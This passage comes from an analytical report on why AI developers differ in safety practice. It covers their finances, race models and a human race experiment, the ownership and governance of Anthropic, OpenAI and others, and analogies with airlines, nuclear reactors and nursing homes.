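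Anthropic is a clearer case, because its prospectus reveals its cash as well as its losses. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. Mowshowitz explains that most of the loss in the first half of the year arose because the company's shares had gained value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. In the third quarter its operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. (Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not always do so, so their revenues are not strictly comparable.)

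Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public. The sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grade, makes a loss but is not short of money.

Neither profits nor cash explains the ranking among the large American developers. If profits decided it, Meta and Google would be ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI may soon provide another test, because its parent company, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in June 2026, too late to affect xAI's failing grade in the summer index. If a shortage of money was holding back xAI's safety work, its grade should improve in the next edition.

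None of this refutes Rose, whose best evidence compares the same firm in good and bad years. Meta and OpenAI differ in their managers, products and aims, which are lasting differences of the kind her method controls for. OpenAI may well be more careful than Meta but less careful than it would be with a secure profit.

The airline evidence is more useful for predicting how one developer will change over time. If money becomes scarce, a developer is most likely to cut things outsiders can't see, such as safety staff, computing power for safety research and the length of internal tests. It would probably keep its published policies longer. The danger should be greatest at smaller developers without a rich parent company, though even Rose's "small" airlines were large for their industry.

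Anthropic could run short of money later. The Associated Press reports that it has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. It already has enough money to cover the first year. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it fell back into an operating loss and that its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. If revenue fell short of these commitments, the company would probably find it easier to shrink a safety team than to get out of a data centre contract.

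OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, while it was making heavy losses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). This was not a cut in safety, and users could see the change immediately, but it suggests that a company may not keep a public promise when it badly needs revenue.

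Madsen's result points instead to times when a firm has nearly reached a goal. For an AI developer, that might be the last weeks of a quarter when it is close to meeting its revenue forecast, or the months before it first sells shares to the public, which OpenAI is now preparing to do. Madsen studied profit targets at airlines, so applying his result to forecasts and share sales is a guess, but his explanation would fit any goal that people badly want to reach.

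A shortage of money could also do more damage to safety work at AI developers than it did at airlines. Airlines had to meet federal safety rules however poor they were, which limited how much they could cut. Madsen calls the industry a conservative test for this reason. AI developers have much more freedom to cut. To measure the effect, researchers would need one developer's unpublished figures for safety staff or testing time from before and after its finances changed.

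## Whether falling behind makes a developer less careful

Many people expect AI developers that are behind to be the least careful about safety, because they need to catch up. Even a developer with plenty of money can be short of time. In the model above, being behind would raise d, the extra cost of each safety dollar, through lost time rather than lost cash.

The argument that falling behind makes a developer less careful needs four premises. First, a developer must earn more by reaching a given capability before its rivals. Second, being careful must take time. Third, a developer that is behind must gain more from saving a month than one that is ahead. Fourth, it must save that month by cutting safety work, rather than by buying more chips or dropping a feature. If the last two premises are false, every developer may still rush too much, but those behind have no special reason to be less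 careful than the rest. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so choosing more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

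A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

The safety level that teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(e·n), where n is the number of teams.
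- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e·n − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With any more safety than that, the second team could profitably undercut it.

In each case s stops at 1. For μ = 2 and e = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
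|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Halving enmity (e) lowers the two-team figures from 33 to 19 percent and from 42 to 23 percent.

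The most direct support for the idea that weaker developers are less careful comes from the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 25 percent, and a team with capability 1.5 chooses 75 percent. But the stronger team always wins, so the weaker team's carelessness never hurts anyone. When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from the front-runner, which is less careful the closer its rival is. It accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster if it is 0.3 ahead, and no chance of disaster if it is a full point ahead.

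Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that two of the model's assumptions are extreme: even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In their own two-player model, luck plays a part, so the weaker player sometimes wins. This adds danger, because weaker players take more risks. But luck also makes cutting corners less useful, so many players put more effort into safety. If players know each other's capabilities, the second effect is larger, except for players who are nearly level. Public knowledge of capabilities is then often safer than secrecy, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually found the opposite.

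Emery and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's system can do harm. The more the overall risk depends on the safety of the loser's system, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be careless and partly because each player relies on the other's precautions. This seems closer to the situation in AI, where a model that helps someone commit fraud or plan a cyberattack does harm whether or not its developer is ahead.

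*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how crowding affects firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. This could explain why a whole industry is careless, but not why one firm is more careless than another.

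### Who gains most from a saved month

Gan attributed 44 to 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing to the contest for a commercial prize. This estimate compares the reduction in risk that developers would require to accept a month's delay, with and without a common rule. Under a common rule, they accept another month if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.0025. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 arises because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

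The contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes, because their effects multiply. If racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39 percent, and the 65 percent figure is the average of the two. Gan also had no direct measure of the value of a head start. The model sets it at whatever level makes developers use half their computing power for capability research, so the result cannot confirm that being first benefits a developer.

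The three developers in Gan's model are identical, so the paper doesn't compare front-runners with the firms behind them, but its payoff formula can be extended to do so. If one developer is a year ahead of both rivals, it has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, and each rival has about a 22 percent chance. Arriving a month sooner would add 1.9 percentage points to the front-runner's chance and 1.3 points to a rival's.

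The front-runner therefore gains more from a saved month, which contradicts the third premise. But it also has more to lose, because it expects to win a larger share of the prize, which a catastrophe would destroy. A saved month raises a developer's chance of winning the prize, and the table shows the value of that increase as a percentage of everything the developer would lose in a catastrophe.

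| Front-runner's lead | Front-runner | Each developer behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One year | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Two years | 1.3% | 1.8% |

By this measure, developers who are behind have more reason to hurry than the front-runner, but the difference is small when the lead is one year. All of them have the most reason to hurry when they are level. The calculation assumes that everyone's next model is equally dangerous, which is unlikely if one developer is two years ahead.

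Care and speed also conflict less directly in Gan's model than the second premise suggests, because developers can take computing power for safety from the share that serves customers rather than from capability research. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the developers race faster by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

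### When the front-runner can afford to wait

In these models each developer commits to one choice. Real developers can watch their rivals and change pace, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a full pause to a sprint, while safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it becomes more likely the further ahead that firm gets.

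A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can still sustain itself, but a race in which both firms always sprint cannot.

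In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. If the front-runner slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the front-runner does better by waiting for it. So the front-runner's decision depends on what it expects the rival to do, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

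When the firms keep a safe pace, the firm behind advances at full speed until it catches up, and the front-runner may pause. The lagging firm's speed is harmless in this model, even though it looks reckless, because only the more capable firm creates danger and the other is developing capabilities its rival already has. A real developer could catch up in capability without catching up in safeguards. The model can't represent this, because both firms in it have the same safety knowledge.

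Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain in the middle range, because the longer a firm can hide its internal models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowledge does harm because teams choose only once, and a front-runner that learns a rival is close learns how much safety it must give up. AI developers release one model after another and react to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game is probably the better guide on this point.

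The clearest theoretical case of a careful leader and a careless pursuer is a model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Each state can pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In one set of conditions, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is confident of winning, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very harmful. Firms might behave the same way, but they have more alternatives than a state that fears subordination, since a firm that loses the race can sell a cheaper product or license a rival's model.

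### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave, whereas models show what would be rational under their assumptions. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each person to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

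In each round, a player chose a safe move, which advanced their company by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

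The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Players chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, made no clear difference. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, the figure was 64 percent, so players did respond to risk, but only when it differed a great deal.

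The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one (a coefficient of about 0.6). The result was statistically significant in every version that included the rival's previous move.

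The evidence on race position is much weaker. In one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the player's first move, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after rounds in which both players had moved safely, which made up at most about four in ten rounds. After a player's own unsafe move, being further ahead was instead estimated to raise the odds of another. Simpler versions, with one effect for all rounds, suggest that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to move unsafely, though this could easily be chance.

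Part of the difficulty is that players in this game can get ahead only by making unsafe moves. People who like unsafe moves therefore tend to be in front, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Controlling for the first move only partly corrects for this. A winner must also have made more unsafe moves than the loser, so the finding that winners played unsafe more often is no evidence for or against the title's claim.

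The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason to take risks. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player certain to lose could make unsafe moves without penalty. A real developer that is behind can still be sued or lose customers if its model does harm.

The title overstates the finding, because "drives" implies a cause and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates do not isolate causes. They also simulated the game with players who either always make the same move or copy their rival's last one. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the three groups, even though none of its players react to being behind. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a careless rival than that falling behind makes them careless. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had language models play the same race and found that the models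 adopted more extreme policies than people, so they are a poor substitute for additional human players.

If developers copy each other's safety standards, one careless release could lower them at every firm, including those in front, and the gaps between firms would shrink. Those gaps should grow if being behind makes a developer careless. Some developers promise to hold back only if their rivals do, which fits copying better.

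### When rivalry makes firms more careful

Rivalry can also increase safety spending when customers notice the harm, as among the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, but their losses offset much of its gain.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect could be. In one example, firms' services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Two such firms would each aim for about 15 percent more safety than would maximise the industry's profit, and five would each aim for about 50 percent more. But competition also reduces profits, so the level of safety each firm aims for falls as more firms enter the market.

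The model has only one provider and nobody in it gains by being early, so it can't show how developers behave in a race. It does suggest that a developer that is behind could compete on safety, if business customers will pay for AI that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes. This wouldn't work for preventing help with biological weapons or a loss of control, because most of the victims would be people other than the customer. A developer that is behind might therefore become more careful about everyday errors and less careful about rare disasters.

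### Reasons for the front-runner to hurry

A front-runner has reason to be careful because it has the most to lose, but it may also gain the most from rushing. A month's delay could drop it out of first place, while a developer in fifth place would still be fifth. The front-runner's models are also the first to reach new and poorly understood capabilities, so the same haste does more damage than it would at a developer further back. That developer can learn from the front-runner's accidents and use whatever safety methods it publishes.

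Being far behind can also make a firm give up. Emery and colleagues cite earlier work on contests in which trailing players who could not see their rivals' progress tried harder than those who knew they were behind. A developer with no hope of catching up gains little from skipping a test, and may aim for a cheaper or more specialised product instead.

The Manhattan Project is a historical example of the leader in a race acting hastily. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States acted as if it might be behind even though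 it was ahead, so fear of losing may affect a developer's caution more than its actual position does.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A front-runner that wants everyone to slow down may be worried about safety, but it would also benefit from keeping its lead, and critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established firms. Musk's support is harder to explain this way, since xAI is not in front. Calling for everyone to slow down is easy, and it doesn't show what any of these companies would do alone.

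### What testing times and grades show

A direct study would compare how long a developer tests its models before and after a rival overtakes it. If being behind makes developers careless, the developer should spend less time testing after it loses the lead. If close races are the problem, testing should be shortest when rivals are about to release similar models, and the front-runner should cut its testing time too.

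The developers' disclosures for 2025 and 2026 contain too little information to show whether falling behind makes a developer less careful. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute how long they gave outside testers. They are close competitors and gave the same answer, so comparing them doesn't help to separate the explanations. A single figure from each also cannot show whether testing times are getting shorter, or whether either company released a model sooner because of a rival.

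Meta is behind OpenAI in capability but was more careful about finishing outside tests before its own staff had broad access to a new model. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that developers who are behind are less careful, since it covers only one practice at two companies.

The three developers with the best grades in the AI Safety Index also lead in capability, and the three with failing grades are behind. This would be surprising if front-runners were generally the most careless.

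But the same pattern could arise even if a developer's position in the race doesn't affect how careful it is, since a larger staff and a stronger model can also lead a developer to test and publish more. The index also compares different companies at one moment, so it can't show whether any of them became less careful after falling behind. A leading developer could also get a good grade while rushing its releases, because the index gives credit for many practices that don't delay a release, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy.

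## Who owns and controls the firm

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety grades in the AI Safety Index and also the most unusual ownership. A trust whose members hold no Anthropic shares chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. None of the other seven companies in the index is publicly known to have a comparable arrangement.

Ownership might explain part of the gap in safety practice between AI developers, but it includes at least four things: whether a firm seeks profit, how much it owes and how soon its owners want their money back, who can overrule its managers, and whether one founder holds control. Each can change without the others, and they may affect safety in different ways.

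### Four ways ownership could affect safety

A firm that seeks only profit ignores harm to outsiders unless it has to pay for it, so it has a low s in the model above. A non-profit can choose to count more of the harm. But the profit motive also gives owners a reason to prevent accidents that would cost them money, and a firm with a guaranteed income has less reason to prevent them.

Debt can weaken an owner's interest in safety even when accidents are expensive. Suppose a firm has assets worth $10 billion and owes $8 billion. An accident that destroys $5 billion of those assets costs the owners their entire $2 billion stake, and the lenders lose the other $3 billion. Interest payments also use up cash, which raises d. An owner who plans to sell in four years also gains little from a precaution that pays off in ten, unless the buyer can see its value and will pay for it.

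People who can overrule a firm's managers could insist on delaying a launch. They will raise safety spending only if their priorities differ from the managers', they hear about problems before the launch, and they can withstand the reaction of staff and investors.

A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors who want faster returns, but investors also can't stop the founder from taking risks. Founder control should widen the differences in safety investment between firms, because more depends on what one person believes.

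### Nuclear reactors sold to competing owners

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States and charged prices that regulators set to cover the utilities' costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

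Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, relative to the others, and their workers received less radiation. Each estimate is imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that the sold reactors increased their output by about 10 percentage points, which gave them more running time in which something could go wrong.

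Hausman suggests that safety improved because an unplanned shutdown costs a competitive seller revenue. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so its owner makes a large profit on each hour of output. As a hypothetical example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If the market price is $20 per megawatt-hour above its running cost, ten days offline cost the owner $4.8 million before repairs. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs loses less from a shutdown.

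The improvement itself is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they regarded as problems in this research's data and methods, and found much smaller and less certain effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Lei and Tsai's criticisms concern shutdowns and do not address the results on fires and radiation. Neither side reported that the sales made reactors less safe, so the original fear has little support.

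Hausman also lists conditions under which the result might not hold. If the regulator is lax or cannot close an unsafe plant, poor maintenance might cost the owner little. An owner about to close a plant for good has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and because of limited liability, an owner would not pay for all the damage from one.

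### Private equity in nursing homes and other workplaces

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studies what happened when these funds bought US nursing homes. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, and about 12,400 homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that funds bought. All the homes were for-profit, so the study compares kinds of for-profit owner and can't show the effect of the profit motive itself.

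A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes shows a 2 percent rise in deaths during the stay and the following 90 days. But the homes began admitting healthier patients after the buyouts, which hides some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that most patients choose a home close to where they live. Of two similar patients, one may go to a private equity home only because it is nearer. With this method, they estimate that going to such a home raises the death rate by 11 percent, or roughly one or two extra deaths per 100 patients.

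The 11 percent applies strictly to patients whose choice depended on distance. A further analysis gives a similar average for all Medicare patients in the sample, with small benefits for some.

Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient after a buyout, while the number of registered nurses rose. The researchers attributed the rise to regulators' closer attention to registered nurses, according to *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), a summary of an earlier draft published by NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper. This resembles the argument about airlines, that a firm is most likely to cut what outsiders can't easily see. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, but their reported net income did not change.

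The funds did not choose homes at random, and Gupta and colleagues could only partly correct for that. They also cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little sign of falling quality, though it did not examine deaths.

Private equity had the opposite effect on workplace injuries. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed 244 publicly traded US companies that private equity bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared these companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. Annual injuries per 100 employees fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to the comparison group, from about 6.7 to between 5.7 and 5.9. The fall appeared in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

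A company could produce such a fall by underreporting injuries, but surprise inspections also found fewer violations. Executives told the researchers that the new owners had collected more information about operations and watched them more closely.

In both studies, more debt went with worse outcomes. Injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing, though this estimate is imprecise, and nursing home quality declined mainly in homes with larger liabilities. Small Canadian airlines with large debts were also less safe.

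The studies may disagree about private equity partly because the funds replaced different kinds of owners. A fund probably has a shorter time horizon than the independent owner of a nursing home, but it may have a longer one than the shareholders of a listed company, who watch quarterly profits. Injuries fell most at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure before the buyout, such as having many investors who traded their shares quickly. Cohn and colleagues call their conclusions on this point speculative.

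### Whether a failure costs the owner money

These industries also differ in how much the owner loses when something goes wrong, and in whether the people who pay can tell good quality from bad.

| New owner | What poor safety costs the owner | Who can see quality | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive power company buys a reactor | Lost sales during shutdowns, and repairs | Inspectors | None clear, or some improvement |
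| Private equity buys a nursing home | Little lost business | Patients have ratings but make little use of them | About 11% more deaths |
| Private equity buys a listed company | Fines, and perhaps higher wages or a lower resale price | Workers and inspectors | 11–15% fewer injuries |

The government pays about 75 percent of an average nursing home's revenue, and earlier research found that patients respond weakly or not at all to published quality information. A home can therefore get worse without losing much income. Gupta and colleagues found that the decline in quality came from homes that depended more than most on Medicare. They also cite research showing that private equity increased nurse availability in homes that faced strong competition and reduced it in homes that did not.

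Injuries cost employers money because inspectors can fine them and workers tend to demand more pay for dangerous jobs. Estimates of this extra pay range from $20,000 to $70,000 per injury. Cohn and colleagues also found that a private equity fund was more likely to sell a company on the stock market, usually the most profitable way to sell, if the company's injuries had fallen further. In another study they cite, restaurants' health ratings improved after private equity firms bought their chains.

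The pattern across the three industries suggests that a strong profit motive makes owners more careful about failures that cost them money and less careful about other failures. Three industries can't prove a general rule, since they differ in many other ways.

Customers may punish an AI developer's everyday errors by switching to a rival, but they can't easily see how well it guards against rare disasters. For those disasters, the developer's position is closer to a nursing home's.

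The shutdown argument also applies only partly to AI. A developer forced to withdraw its models would lose revenue, as the owner of an idle reactor does. Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $185 million a day. But testing a model for an extra month before release also costs revenue. The reactors Hausman studied were already running, so good maintenance helped their owners sell more. She did not study whether competition would make an owner start up a new reactor too soon.

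### Who controls each AI developer

The table shows who controlled the nine companies in the AI Safety Index in late 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Who holds control | Special body to protect its mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders elect three | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Safety and Security Committee |
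| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | Google's parent company, Alphabet | None known |
| Meta | Listed for-profit company | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | None known |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit, part of Alibaba | Alibaba | None known |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | For-profit companies | Their owners | None known |

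Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers received little control. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to elect three directors. A trust elects the other four through its own share. Neither share gives its holder any profit. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their stock normally has no vote.

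The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Amodei holds only about 2 percent, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's share of the vote has no expiry date.

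Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the trust as a response to externalities, the effects of a company's decisions on people outside it. Public benefit status allows directors to consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The trust is meant to make most of the directors answer to someone without a financial stake, mainly for decisions about extreme risks.

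The trust has five seats, and its members choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms. In October 2026 they were a global health executive, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Another trustee had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The prospect of a senior job at the company could make a trustee less willing to confront it, though his move is not evidence of how he acted as a trustee.

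Other people at Anthropic can limit the trust's power. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. When Anthropic first described the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trust's consent. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, could not find this mechanism in the company's charter shortly before the share sale. It is probably in the trust agreement, which is not public.

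A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and owns a stake in it that was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. In September 2026, the foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee, a prominent safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. The committee now seems to have more technical knowledge of AI safety than Anthropic's trust does, but the foundation is less separate from OpenAI than the trust is from Anthropic, because Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's.

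When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it formally promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds less than 15 percent of Meta's shares but more than half the votes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026, so outside shareholders are unlikely to change how xAI works against his wishes. Alphabet's founders also hold shares with extra votes.

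### Who can stop a release

Whether managers hold back a model on their own depends on how cautious they are. Ownership matters when managers want to release it and someone else wants them to wait.

Accounts of Anthropic's trust differ on whether it can intervene directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If so, to block a release the trust would have to persuade its directors to do it, or replace them with others who would. This could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it would be slow if a dangerous model were due out in a week.

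A vacancy can weaken the trust further. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. By early October, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

OpenAI's committee has a more direct power. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted.

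The closest thing to a test of such powers came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. The dispute was not about a particular release, and a narrower decision, such as delaying a release by a month, might have provoked less resistance.

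Staff and investors could put similar pressure on Anthropic's directors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Investors can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' stock and make it harder for the company to raise money.

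Anthropic's suppliers also have contractual rights if it misses rent payments, and their contracts govern when it can draw on promised financing. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, a long release delay could cut the revenue Anthropic needs for its computing bills, so its fixed commitments could influence release decisions much as debt does. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target.

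### Whether structure explains the grades

The AI Safety Index can't clearly show whether a special legal structure makes a developer safer, because developers earn marks in its governance domain for the structure itself. Anthropic's high grade therefore partly reflects credit for having its trust, whether or not the trust makes the company safer.

This direct effect is small. Without the governance domain, Anthropic's overall score would fall from 2.66 to about 2.6, OpenAI's would rise from 2.28 to about 2.3, Google DeepMind's would rise from 2.01 to about 2.1, and Meta's would stay at about 1.3. The order of the top four would not change. Reviewers who admire a company's structure might also score it more generously in other domains, which this calculation can't correct for.

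Even without this circularity, the timing casts doubt on the idea that the trust made Anthropic careful. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its White House commitments by the end of 2024, more than a year before the trust appointed most of the company's directors. The founders also designed the trust themselves. If concern about AI risk led them both to create it and to spend more on safety, Anthropic would have both the trust and the higher spending even if the trust had never changed a decision.

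Comparisons between the other companies add little evidence that structure explains safety scores. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams both belong to profitable, listed advertising companies whose founders hold extra votes, but Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher. Founders also have special voting rights at Anthropic and SpaceX, so companies with this feature range from the best grade to a failing one. That range fits the expectation that founder control widens differences between companies, but it doesn't explain why these founders differ.

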